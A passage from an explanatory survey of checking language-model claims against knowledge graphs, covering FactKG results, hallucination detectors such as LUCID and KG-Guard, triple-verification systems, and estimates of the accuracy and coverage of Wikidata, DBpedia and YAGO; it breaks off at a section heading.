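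Both models cited specific triples in every answer, about six on average for GPT-4.1-mini. The citations make a verdict easier to inspect, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not check whether the cited triples justified the verdicts.

### Arguing both sides

The most recent result on FactKG, from September 2026, comes from DARE, a system built by Li and colleagues. It runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with no training on FactKG. One copy of the model selects relevant triples. A second copy argues that these triples support the claim, then that they refute it, and scores each argument from 0 to 1. If the scores differ by at least 0.5, a third copy gives the verdict. If not, the system fetches triples about the entities it has just found and tries again, for up to five rounds.

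Li and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that Aaron Boogaard came from Canada, where French is one of the languages. In the first round, the system finds Boogaard's birthplace but nothing about languages, and the scores are 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against. It then looks up Canada and finds the triple for French, and the scores change to 0.95 and 0.10. PGR, a rival system that has GPT-4o write a small program to query the graph, failed on this claim because its query did not match "from" to the right relation.

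DARE scored 88.1% overall, compared with 86.8% for PGR. On multi-hop claims, DARE scored 77.3%. When the model assessed the claim from a single perspective instead of arguing both sides, accuracy fell by 25 points and the system accepted far too many claims. GPT-4.1-mini had erred in the opposite direction, so language models don't share one bias that a designer could correct for. Giving DARE all the neighbouring triples without selecting the relevant ones lowered its score by 16 points, which suggests that irrelevant triples are still a problem even when the model has room to read them.

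Li and colleagues describe 88.1% as the state of the art, but they leave out BERT trained with triples, which scored more than four points higher. DARE's advantage is that it needs no labelled examples, while BERT needed 86,000. DARE also instructs the model to use its own knowledge when the triples are irrelevant, so some of its correct verdicts may have come from memory.

BERT's lead also disappears on harder claims. Li and colleagues ran a second test, Fact-FOLX-KG, which includes claims with quantifiers (words such as "all" or "some"), counts and comparisons between entities. On claims without these, BERT and DARE both scored above 92%. Over the whole test, DARE scored 79.3% and BERT 70.1%. BERT's score was less than two points higher than that of a BERT model that wasn't given the triples.

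### What FactKG leaves out

All of FactKG's claims come from DBpedia, and according to *KG-GPT* (2023), DBpedia can verify every one, so the verdict *not found* never arises. The label "refuted" covers both claims that conflict with a triple and existence claims, like the one about Haring, for which DBpedia has no triple. In effect, the benchmark uses the closed-world assumption, and a checker gains points by answering "refuted" whenever it finds nothing.

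FactKG also doesn't test splitting or linking, because its claims are already separate sentences and, as Gautam and Pop point out, come with their DBpedia entities identified. Errors in those steps would lower these scores.

The false claims are also artificial. BERT gets 65.2% from the claims alone, well above the 51% from always giving the same answer. Gautam and Pop got 68% in the same way with RoBERTa, a similar model. These models may have learned a few of the facts, but they may also have picked up signs of how the false claims were made, which a chatbot's own errors may not have. The labels record agreement with a 2015 copy of DBpedia, including any errors in it.

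### Checking what models write

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on text that the models wrote themselves. Its program picks a random Wikidata entity and three of its relations, then asks the model for an overview of about 200 words. For instance, it might ask about Robin Williams and require his occupation, place of birth and children. The program first compares the answer with a Wikipedia description to check whether the model is writing about the right entity, then looks for each of the three Wikidata facts.

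GPT-5 scored highest of the 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 65.6%. The score is adjusted for difficulty and includes partial credit for admitting ignorance. Omitted facts count as wrong, and false statements about anything other than the three relations usually go unnoticed. The score therefore measures how much of the graph's information a model can reproduce, not the share of its statements that are true.

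How well the program read the answers is more relevant to checking. Nine graduate students repeated samples of its work and agreed with it 87.7% of the time on whether an answer stated a given fact, and 78–79% of the time on whether the answer described the right entity. A GPT-3.5 judge did worse on both (79.2% and 73.5%). So even when they had the right fact and only one text to compare it with, the program and the students disagreed on about one fact in eight. If a checker made independent errors at that rate, it would get every verdict right in only about a quarter of ten-claim answers.

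*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system built at the drug company Novo Nordisk to check biomedical answers. The system is one of the few that allow all three verdicts. It splits an answer into triples and compares each with the documents the chatbot retrieved and with a private graph drawn from research papers, clinical trials and patents. If the graph has no matching triple, the system looks for documents that mention both entities and tests whether their text supports the claim.

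On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with matching research abstracts, TripleCheck had an F1 score of 0.70, and a text-only entailment model trained on medical language had 0.79. Neither was trained on SciFact. González and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the abstracts supported it, whatever the graph contained, so these scores aren't a clean comparison of graphs with text.

About 10% of the claims that SciFact labels as unsupported or contradicted had support in TripleCheck's graph. One of them was that vitamin B12 deficiency raises the level of homocysteine, an amino acid, in the blood. The graph was right that this is true, but SciFact's label was also correct because the abstract supplied with the claim didn't support it. An expert who reviewed 30 of the claims also found some "supported" labels that the abstracts did not justify. Some of a checker's apparent errors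 are therefore disagreements about which evidence should count.

### When a model strays from the triples

Many checkers leave the final comparison to a language model and rely on it to follow the triples it receives. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in question answering. They collected answers from three systems that look up triples and pass them to a language model, then had people check the answers. On average, 29.65% of the answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the triples or established facts, or was not supported by them.

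In one case, the question asked for a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The model had triples identifying "MarketMakers" as a business conference with that sponsor. It instead went by the name and chose "Dealmakers Expo", which had the same sponsor, explaining that it "sounds like a business-focused event".

Zhu and colleagues then built a detector for such errors, called LUCID. It measures how much attention the model gives each entity and relation while it writes, and feeds those measurements to a graph neural network. Over nine combinations of system and question set, LUCID classified 66–79% of answers correctly, but a detector that passed every answer would be right about 70% of the time on average. LUCID is better at ranking answers by risk. Given a faulty answer and a sound one, it assigns the higher risk to the faulty one 72–81% of the time. When the researchers sent only the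 risky answers from a small model to a much larger one, accuracy stayed within about 1% of using the large model for everything, at less than half the cost.

LUCID needs access to the model's internals, while *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) needs only the question, the triples and the answer. It marks the entities the model gave as answers, links the question to the entities mentioned in it, and runs a small graph neural network that labels each answer as sound or hallucinated. The table gives F1 scores for catching wrong answers on three question sets. WebQSP has real search queries, CWQ has more complex questions built from them, and PUGG is in Polish.

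| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa, reading the triples as text | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Asking the model ten more times and flagging answers that rarely recur | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

Over 71% of the answers in CWQ and PUGG were wrong, so flagging everything (the last row) already scores 83.5, and KG-Guard's 84.3 on PUGG is hardly an improvement. Its result on WebQSP, where about half of the answers were wrong, is much stronger evidence. GPT-5-mini did badly on WebQSP because it caught only 45% of the wrong answers, although about 85% of its flags were correct.

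KG-Guard's lead over RoBERTa on WebQSP also reverses the FactKG result, where reading triples as text easily beat graph networks. However, KG-Guard judges whether an entity answers a question, while a FactKG checker judges whether a sentence is true. The networks also differ, since KG-Guard gives each relation an embedding of its name, whereas Upadhyay and colleagues describe a network that starts from the names of the entities. A network without relation names would have trouble telling a ship's builder from its owner, so the poor FactKG scores may reflect that design more than graph networks in general.

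Sawczyn and colleagues also returned KG-Guard's flags to the model and asked it to try again, for up to five rounds. The share of questions with a completely correct set of answers rose from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQSP, with similar gains on the other two datasets. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and many questions still had a flagged answer after the fifth. Because every round used the same triples, the model could never recover an answer missing from them.

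## How accurate are the graphs themselves?

Even a checker that reads a graph perfectly will give wrong verdicts where the graph is wrong. For instance, if the graph has the wrong birth date for someone, the checker will flag a model's correct date, and it will mark the date as *supported* if the model makes the same mistake as the graph. How often these errors happen depends on graph accuracy, the share of the graph's triples that are true.

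### Measuring accuracy from a sample

Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, put Wikidata at about 1.5 billion statements, far too many for people to check one by one. Researchers instead draw triples at random, have people judge each one true or false, and use the share of true ones as an estimate. If people judge *n* triples and find a share *p* of them true, the 95% confidence interval for the whole graph is approximately:

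*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose 388 triples in a sample of 400 are true. Then *p* is 0.97 and the margin is 1.7 percentage points, so the graph's accuracy is probably between 95.3% and 98.7%. The share of false triples, which cause wrong verdicts, is therefore probably between 1.3% and 4.7%, and the upper figure is more than three times the lower. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 4,500 judgments. These figures would be almost the same for a graph of a million triples or a billion.

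Random sampling is slow because a judge may have to research an actor, then a mountain, then a chemical. Cluster sampling instead draws entities, with probability proportional to their number of triples, and the judge checks up to about five triples for each. The average accuracy across the sampled entities is an unbiased estimate of the graph's accuracy. When Martinelli and colleagues applied a version of this method to entity links, it took experts about 29% less time than a random sample of the same size. The formula above doesn't apply to cluster samples, because triples about one entity often share a mistake. The margin of error must instead be calculated from how much accuracy varies between the sampled entities.

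*KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016) reduces the number of human judgments needed by using each one to evaluate several facts. Once a person confirms that Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, the program infers that Joe Louis Arena is a stadium and that the Red Wings are a sports team. On 1,860 sports facts, KGEval needed 140 judgments to produce an accuracy estimate within 0.5 points of the figure from judging every fact. Random sampling needed 623 judgments and was off by 1.3 points. The saving depends on the inference rules being correct, which Ojha and Talukdar assume.

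The people who judge the facts make mistakes too. Ojha and Talukdar paid experienced crowd workers one cent per fact, and on 100 test facts the workers agreed with experts about 93% of the time. A confidence interval doesn't account for these mistakes because it covers only sampling error.

### Figures for NELL, YAGO and DBpedia

Ojha and Talukdar published accuracy figures for two automatically built graphs, NELL and YAGO. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon project, extracted facts from web pages every day from January 2010 to September 2018, according to *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024). YAGO combines facts from Wikipedia with WordNet, a database of English words. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) is a much more recent study of DBpedia.

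| Graph and sample | Year | Triples judged | Judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, sports facts | 2016 | 1,860 | 91.3% |
| YAGO2, mixed facts | 2016 | 1,386 | 99.2% |
| DBpedia, 50 well-known entities | 2026 | 1,243 | 81% |
| DBpedia, 50 random entities | 2026 | 208 | 95% |

The first two figures are ten years old, and neither comes from a random sample of the whole graph. Ojha and Talukdar picked facts involved in their inference rules, which may be more or less accurate than the rest. YAGO2's error rate of 0.8% is much smaller than the 7% disagreement between the crowd workers and the experts, so the judges' mistakes could have changed it considerably.

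The DBpedia figures are new, but they measure whether triples make sense, not whether they are true. Andrade and colleagues wanted triples that software could turn into readable text, so two of them labelled each triple by whether it made sense, following guidelines to disregard factual accuracy. A triple with a plausible but wrong birth year would therefore count as valid, while a basically true one would count as invalid if another relation fitted much better. The team also counted every "unsure" triple as invalid. The 81% and 95% are still useful evidence of how much of DBpedia is garbled.

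The well-known entities did worse, which is surprising because their Wikipedia articles get more attention. This may be partly because Andrade and colleagues took at most ten triples per relation for each entity. A famous city can be the birthplace in thousands of triples, nearly all of them correct, and the limit removes most of these. The well-known group also includes abstract topics such as knowledge and emotion, which fit poorly into relations designed for people and places. With only 50 entities in each group, a few bad entries could also make a large difference.

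### A partial audit of Wikidata

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, audited Wikidata as a by-product of other work. Li was estimating the size of language models from the number of obscure facts they know, and took 557 of the test questions from Wikidata. To make sure the answers were right, Li compared Wikidata's values for little-known entities with Wikipedia and other sources on the web. The share that passed varied enormously between relations:

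| Relation | Passed the web check |
|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% |
| Film director | 67–100% |
| Founder of an organisation | 75% |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

These percentages rest on about 120 checks, roughly a dozen per relation. If 3 of 12 headquarters passed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. A failed check also doesn't always mean that Wikidata was wrong. The most common problem was an ambiguous question, such as when "Putnam" was founded, with no indication of which Putnam. Most failures on founding years came from Li's own program, which sometimes fetched the wrong date. For the George Eastman Museum, it took the building's year (1905), although Wikidata correctly had 1947 for the museum.

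Of the 119 changes Li made to the questions, only four corrected an answer, while 64 added detail to make the question clear and 51 replaced the question. The audit is therefore weak evidence about Wikidata's overall accuracy, but it gives good reason to expect some relations to be far less reliable than others.

### How graphs go wrong

Graphs that software builds from text typically contain extraction mistakes. One DBpedia triple gives Baghdad as the occupation of Ibn al-Tilmidh, a physician from that city, and another gives the Greek language as someone's nationality. A program can catch many of these mistakes by checking types, because an occupation should not be a city. Andrade and colleagues ran such a check on about 600,000 triples, but it also rejected many correct ones. In DBpedia, for example, only academic journals are supposed to have an "academic discipline", so the check rejected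 the triple linking Albert Einstein to physics.

Other values are out of date. At the time of Li's audit, Wikidata still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of the streaming company Roku, which had moved to San Jose in 2019. A checker would flag a claim that Roku was based in San Jose and support a claim that it was based in Los Gatos. Type checks can't catch this error because both values are cities.

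In a third kind of error, the graph links two things that are related but records the wrong relation. Wikidata listed the foundry Susse Frères as the creator of *L'Homme qui marche I*, a bronze sculpture by Alberto Giacometti. The foundry cast the bronze, but a reader who asks who created it wants the artist. Wikidata also credited the screenplay of the film *Lady Snowblood* to Kazuo Kamimura, who illustrated the original manga, instead of to the screenwriter, Norio Osada. Other values are just wrong, such as the founding year of Makran Medical College, which was 2015 in Wikidata and 2017 in Wikipedia.

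Graphs can also contain conflicting values. DBpedia draws on several language editions of Wikipedia, which don't always match. In Wikidata, two values for one relation may both be right, but they often need qualifiers to explain why. Adam and Kliegr cite a 2024 study by Santos and colleagues that found over a million Wikidata statements with several values but a required qualifier missing.

A qualifier can even reverse the meaning of a triple. *What a Publication Tells You* (2022) gives the example of (Barack Obama, born in, Kenya), which Wikidata held with a qualifier marking it as part of a conspiracy theory. A program that fetches only the triple would find support for a false claim, even though Wikidata's editors had recorded it properly. Claims about disputed territory are harder still to check. Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, but China and the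 Philippines claim it too, so a checker would flag an answer that assigned it to either of them.

Because anyone can edit Wikidata, someone can also enter a false value on purpose. Until another editor reverses the change, a checker that queries Wikidata will treat the value like any other. A checker can use the revision history to distinguish a recent value from one that has stood for years, which can help it find doubtful statements. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) uses the history as one of three signals for flagging likely errors across the whole graph.

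### Why better models need better graphs

When Li corrected the test's wrong reference answers, some model answers that had been marked wrong turned out to be right. In a checking system, each of these would have been a false alarm. How often this happens depends on the accuracy of both the model and the graph, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a graph holds a value for every claim and is 97% accurate. The model's errors and the graph's errors are independent, and when both are wrong they never give the same value. A model that is right 80% of the time makes 1,000 claims:

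- 800 claims are true, but the graph has a wrong value for 3% of them, so 24 true claims come out as *contradicted*.
- 200 claims are false, and all of them come out as *contradicted*, because the graph has either the right value or a different wrong one.

That makes 224 contradictions, of which 24, or about 11%, are false alarms. If the model is instead right 95% of the time, the graph contradicts about 28.5 of its 950 true claims and all 50 of its false ones, so about 36% of the contradictions are false alarms. The share rises because the model makes fewer errors for the graph to catch, even though the graph is just as accurate as before.

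In general, if the model's accuracy is *a* and the graph's is *g*:

share of contradictions that are false alarms = *a*(1 − *g*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *a*)]

| Model's accuracy | Graph 90% accurate | Graph 97% accurate | Graph 99.5% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 11% | 2% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 91% | 75% | 33% |

When the model is about as accurate as the graph, a contradiction is about equally likely to come from an error in either one. To keep false alarms at 11% as the model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy, the graph would have to improve from 97% to about 99.4%. If the graph didn't keep pace, a system that automatically replaced contradicted claims with the graph's values would do more harm as the model improved. All of these figures assume that the checker never misreads a claim or a triple, and any misreadings would raise them.

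The example assumes that every relation in the graph is equally accurate, which Li's audit suggests is unrealistic. If only 25% of the headquarters in a graph are current and a model names the right headquarters 80% of the time, three out of four contradictions will be false alarms. For river mouths, there may be almost no false alarms. A designer would do better to measure accuracy separately for each relation and ignore contradictions from unreliable relations than to rely on one figure for the whole graph.

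The assumption that errors never coincide is also doubtful, since language models, DBpedia and YAGO all draw on Wikipedia. Suppose that 10 of the graph's 30 errors match those of the 95% accurate model. Contradictions then fall to 60, of which 20 are false alarms. The false-alarm share is slightly lower, at 33%, but the checker now marks 10 of the 50 false claims as *supported*, so nobody will look at them again.

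### Checking the graph against documents

One way to improve a graph is to reverse the checking process and look for text that confirms the graph's triples. Adam and Kliegr give a language model one triple and one paragraph from a web page or article, and ask whether the paragraph directly proves the triple, gives some indication that it is true, or doesn't support it. Only direct proof counts as confirmation. They tested the method on 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of constructed false ones. Of the statements it confirmed, 88% were true, but it confirmed only 44% of the true statements.

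Half the statements in the test set were false, which makes the method look worse than it might be in practice. The two percentages imply that it confirmed about 6% of the false statements. At that rate, if a graph were already 97% accurate, the triples the method confirmed would be about 99.6% accurate. A checker that used only those triples would reduce the false-alarm share for a 95% accurate model from 36% to about 7%, but it would lose more than half of the graph's true facts. Type checks involve a similar trade-off. After Andrade and colleagues repaired some of DBpedia's definitions, their strictest filter raised the share of valid triples for well-known entities from 81% to 98%, but it also discarded 27% of the valid ones.

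Newer systems search more persistently. AgentKGV (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), developed for company graphs, first decides whether it can judge a triple from memory. If not, it writes a search query, reads the top five documents, and rewrites the query if they aren't enough to judge the triple. For a triple about the author of *Hamlet*, it might try "Hamlet written by" and then "Hamlet author". It can repeat this for up to eight rounds.

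Heo and colleagues trained the small model that runs AgentKGV in two stages. They first trained it on successful searches by a much larger model, then on its own attempts, adding a point for each correct verdict and subtracting a fraction of a point for every search after the first. The second stage cut the average number of searches per triple from 3.24 to 1.63, with no loss of accuracy.

AgentKGV had a macro-F1 of 0.871 on 999 English triples with relations that were rare in training. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false triples.) The same model scored 0.656 from memory and 0.777 with a single search. Heo and colleagues made the false triples by replacing each object with a similar one, so they were artificial but fairly difficult.

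AgentKGV did much worse on real errors. Heo and colleagues also tested it on 451 triples from a Korean company's graph, 114 of which human annotators had found to be false. Macro-F1 fell to 0.608. For the false triples alone, F1 was 0.42, while a program that rejected every triple would score 0.40. The two tests also differed in language, subject matter and search engine, so the drop isn't entirely due to the kind of error. Even so, the company test is closer to what a graph's owner would face.

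*Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, a triple-checking method that needs no training. SHARP looks up similar cases in a library of 200 worked examples and writes a plan for checking the triple. It then uses five tools, which retrieve definitions, neighbouring triples, paths of up to three steps between two entities, Wikipedia text and web search results. The graph tools hide the triple being checked and any restatement of it, so that it can't count as evidence for itself.

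SHARP correctly judged whether a triple was true or false for 87.1% of triples from Freebase and 93.6% from Wikidata. Half of the triples in each test had been made false by replacing one entity with another of the same type. Without Wikipedia and the web, accuracy fell to 75.7% on Freebase and 80.5% on Wikidata. The graph's own structure is therefore not enough to verify its triples, because an outdated headquarters location, for example, can be consistent with the facts around it.

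Most of SHARP's rejections would be mistakes in ordinary use, where most triples are true, as with GPT-4.1-mini on FactKG. SHARP accepted 89% of the true triples from Wikidata. That figure and its overall accuracy imply that it rejected about 98% of the false ones. In 1,000 triples from a graph that is 97% accurate, it would catch about 29 of the 30 errors but also reject about 106 true triples. Ma and colleagues recommend sending cases with conflicting or insufficient evidence to a human curator instead of letting SHARP update the graph. They read the evidence behind 100 of its correct verdicts and found that it supported the verdict in only 84.

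### When a language model builds and checks the graph

Companies increasingly use language models to extract triples from documents. If a model extracts a false triple from a sentence, the same model may repeat the mistake when checking the graph, and the error will go undetected. In 2016, Ojha and Talukdar argued that people have to do at least part of the judging, because a program that could reliably recognise false triples could be used to keep them out of the graph in the first place.

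The verification systems reduce this circularity to different degrees. Adam and Kliegr go furthest by telling the model to use only the paragraph it is given. In their example of why this matters, Llama 3 wrongly denied from memory that Václav Havel had received the Concordia Prize. AgentKGV allows verdicts from memory when the model is confident, but Heo and colleagues had the larger model search whenever it was unsure, so that the small one would learn to do the same. SHARP hides the triple being tested, but its language model's training data may have included the same fact.

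Outside documents aren't always independent evidence either. Many web pages copy from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia displays some values from Wikidata, so a false value can spread from the graph to a page that then appears to confirm it.

The circularity is worst when the same model also writes the answers the graph is meant to check. In the extreme case, a model fills a graph from memory and then repeats those facts to a user. Every error in the answer then has a matching triple, so the checker finds no contradictions and marks every false claim as *supported*. A second language model could catch some of these errors, but only those it doesn't share with the first. Measuring how many remain still requires a random sample and human judges.

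## How much of what a model says can a graph decide?

A graph can't decide a claim it has no information about, however accurate it is. Coverage, the share of claims the graph has the facts to decide, therefore limits how many claims a checker can decide. If a graph covers only a third of a model's claims, even a checker that makes no mistakes will return *not found* for the other two thirds.

### Missing facts and awkward statements

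A graph can't decide some claims because nobody has entered the fact. Wikidata has a relation for place of birth, so an editor could easily add a missing birthplace. Other claims don't fit into triples. One example, from *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024), is the claim that Crater Lake is the main feature of Crater Lake National Park and is famous for its deep blue colour and clear water. Wikidata has a triple that places the lake in the park, but the system found nothing about the water. An editor could add (Crater Lake, colour, blue), but that wouldn't settle whether the blue is deep or whether the lake is famous for it.

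Opinions, matters of degree and most explanations are also hard to check against a graph. A triple can record that two countries signed a treaty in a certain year, but not that one of them signed reluctantly. Some causal claims can be checked. When Dammu and colleagues checked a text about rising autism rates, a fact in Wikidata contradicted its claim that vaccines cause autism, but the text's other two claims remained undecided. Autism diagnoses have risen, mostly because of more testing, and a reader would need that explanation more than any single triple.

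For some relations, it isn't clear what a complete graph would contain. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count. Similarly, the number of islands a country has depends on whether rocks and islets are included. A graph can be complete only for relations with a clear definition, such as place of birth or membership of the United Nations.

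### Estimating how complete a graph is

For a well-defined relation, completeness is a simple fraction, which Razniewski and colleagues call recall:

recall = facts in the graph ÷ facts in an ideal, complete graph

If Marie Curie won 37 awards and a graph lists two of them, its recall for her awards is 2 ÷ 37, or about 5%. No complete graph exists to count from, so someone has to estimate the total. Sometimes a text gives the total directly, such as the number of people who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

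Another way comes from counting animals. A biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the next day's catch have marks, the seven were probably about 40% of all the fish, so the pond has about 7 ÷ 0.4, or 17. To apply this to Wikidata, researchers treat each edit as a catch. If a class has *D* entries, and editors touch *n* of them in some period, *f* of them only once, then:

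estimated true number = *D* ÷ (1 − *f* ÷ *n*)

Suppose Wikidata has 900 bridges in some country, and editors touch 200 of them in a year, 20 of them just once. Those 20 are 10% of the 200, so the method estimates that 10% of the country's bridges are missing from Wikidata. That gives a total of 900 ÷ 0.9, or 1,000 bridges, of which about 100 are missing. In tests on eight classes in Wikidata, such estimates converged on the true number for five. The method depends on editors picking entries more or less at random, which is doubtful, since most editors keep to a few subjects that interest them.

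A program can also look for gaps inside existing entries. Everyone has a date of birth, so a person's entry is incomplete without one, but it may be complete without a spouse. The program compares subclasses to work out which relations are obligatory. If a much higher share of royal consorts than of women in general have a recorded spouse, marriage can't be obligatory for women. On YAGO and Wikidata, 80% of the relations this method labelled obligatory really were, but it found only 40% of the obligatory ones.

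A graph can have low recall and still have high coverage of a model's claims. A graph with two of Curie's 37 awards could decide most of what a model writes about her awards if models usually mention those two. The example graph in Razniewski and colleagues has her Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in chemistry, so it would miss a very common claim. The only way to find a graph's coverage is to test it on claims the model makes.

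### Finished lists and stored negatives

A checker can decide more claims if it knows which lists in the graph are complete. Suppose a graph names eight people whose research Curie supervised, and a model adds Louis de Broglie. Under the open-world assumption, the checker labels the claim *not found*. But if an editor has marked the list as complete, or a reliable source gives the total as eight, the checker labels it *contradicted*.

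Few lists have such a mark, so checkers often guess whether a list is complete. The local closed-world assumption treats any list with at least one value as complete. The example graph lists two awards for Curie but not her chemistry prize, so a checker using this assumption would reject the true claim that she won it. Checkers can guess better by combining several signals, such as whether the person has a long Wikipedia article and whether the list has stayed the same over recent editions of the graph. One program learned rules from lists that people had judged for completeness, then predicted which other lists were complete. Razniewski and colleagues report F1 scores of 90–100% on nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was spouses, because it is hard to tell whether someone has been married more often than the graph shows.

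Some of the nine, such as birthplace and nationality, were easy because they have only one or two values per person. A designer could reasonably let a checker contradict claims about birthplaces but return *not found* for an unlisted spouse.

A graph can also store facts about what is not the case, such as that Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics. There are far too many true negatives to store them all, so Razniewski and colleagues recommend storing only notable ones, such as that Switzerland is not a member of the European Union or that Curie did not discover uranium, and not trivial ones, such as that Hawking did not win Wimbledon. The Curie example corrects a common misconception that a model trained on web text may well repeat.

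Stored negatives also help confirm true claims that contain "never". ClaimVer correctly contradicted a statement that Southwest Airlines had never operated a Boeing 737, because Wikidata lists the airline as an operator of the 737 MAX. But if an airline had never flown a 737, no ordinary triple could confirm that, and the checker would need either a stored negative or a complete list of the airline's aircraft.

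### Which subjects Wikidata covers thinly

Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, reviewed 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata. Western artists have about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks about nine times as many as non-Western artworks. Ripoll and colleagues attribute this to Wikidata itself, because the number and importance of the artists don't explain it. Coverage of people also depends on how developed their country is, and the difference is larger than readers' interests would suggest.

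The evidence on women is more mixed. Women account for fewer than 22% of entries, presumably counting only entries about people, but one study found that Wikidata reflects the real gender imbalance while Wikipedia exaggerates it. Entries about women and men are similar in quality. Coverage of occupations is also uneven, partly because Wikidata's notability requirement excludes most people with everyday jobs. Eleven languages supply half of the content and most languages have almost none, so a checker may also fail to match a name written in a language outside those eleven.

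Because of these gaps, the checker will raise more false alarms about some subjects than others. If a model writes equally accurate biographies of a French painter and a Nigerian one, the checker will probably return *not found* more often for the Nigerian painter.

Wikidata can check fewer claims than its size suggests, because many of its entries are for scholarly articles. According to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), it had 45.5 million of these in July 2026 and 77.3 million other entries. The article entries are useful for checking citations but not most other claims. The other entries often have few statements. *Beyond Questions* drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, keeping only those with a reasonably long article and at least ten Wikidata statements. Even so, 62% had fewer than 20 statements, and only 5% had 50 or more.

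Language models also write about many things that Wikidata doesn't list. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph extracted from GPT-4.1. A program asked the model to state everything it could about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each new name in the answer, and so on through ten layers. The resulting graph had 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, and only 43% of those entities were in Wikidata.

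Some of the other 57% of entities, those missing from Wikidata, could be inventions, but most are real. A separate check verified that 85.3% of the entities existed. Even if every entity that failed this check was missing from Wikidata, about three quarters of the missing ones would still be real. The crawl goes deeper into obscure subjects than most users do, so Wikidata should contain more than 43% of the entities in a chatbot's ordinary answers.

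### ClaimVer's undecided claims

ClaimVer gives a more direct estimate because it counts how many claims in ordinary sentences Wikidata can decide. The system first replaces pronouns with names and links each name to its Wikidata entry. It then searches outward from all the entries at once until the searches meet, keeping up to four paths of at most three steps between any two entries. A small language model receives the text and the triples along these paths. In a single pass, it splits the text into claims, gives each a verdict, lists the triples it relied on and writes a short explanation. The display colours each claim green, amber or red.

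The labels are "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", which correspond to *supported*, *not found* and *contradicted*. Dammu and colleagues trained and tested the model on answers from WikiQA, a collection of questions answered with sentences from Wikipedia. The labels came out as follows:

| Label | Training claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Supported* | 998 (19%) | 316 (19%) |
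| *Not found* | 3,546 (66%) | 1,068 (64%) |
| *Contradicted* | 798 (15%) | 293 (17%) |
| Total | 5,342 | 1,677 |

About two thirds of the claims were undecided, even though the sentences came from Wikipedia, and Dammu and colleagues kept only those that mentioned at least two Wikidata entities. The undecided share could easily be higher for a chatbot's answers on other subjects.

However, "extrapolatory" means only that the retrieved triples didn't decide the claim, and the search may have missed triples that would have decided it. The search looks for paths between entities, so it would probably miss a birth date that Wikidata has, because dates and numbers aren't entities. The counts also don't distinguish between missing facts and statements that triples express badly.

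GPT-4 first labeled the claims, following two long sets of instructions, and people then checked the labels by hand. Dammu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often chose the wrong label, and they acknowledge that some mistakes remain, so the true share of undecided claims could be somewhat higher or lower than two thirds.

The best of the eight models they trained, Solar-10.7B, was 89% accurate. That figure covers only the 1,031 test claims that Solar had extracted in exactly the same words as the reference, which leaves out 39% of the test set. It also measures agreement with labels first generated by GPT-4. In one of the paper's examples, the model was too lenient and marked as *supported* a claim that Airbus is based in Blagnac, a suburb of Toulouse. The three triples it cited put Airbus Operations in France, Airbus Corporate Jets in Toulouse, and Blagnac in France. None of them puts Airbus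 in Blagnac or describes Blagnac as a suburb.

ClaimVer also gives each text an overall score between 0 and 1. A claim earns 2 points if it is *supported* and −1 if it is *contradicted*. An undecided claim earns 1 point if the model found related triples and 0 if it found none. The system multiplies these points by a match score, half of which measures how similar the claim and the triples are in meaning and half how many of their entities coincide. It combines the results for all the claims into a number *x* and converts this into the final score:

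score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ*x*)), where γ is 3 if *x* is negative and 1 otherwise

The larger γ makes contradictions count for more. For the false claim about Southwest Airlines, the match score is 0.933, so *x* is −0.933 and the final score is 0.06.

The published formula defines *x* as the sum over all claims, but the paper's example scores fit an average much better. For Crater Lake, the supported claim has a match score of 0.942 and the claim about the water scores 0, so the average is (2 × 0.942 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.942, which the formula converts to the published score of 0.72. Without the claim about the water, the score would be 0.87. A text can therefore lose points for a true statement just because Wikidata doesn't cover it, and a low score may reflect either errors or poor coverage.

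### How informative is "not found"?

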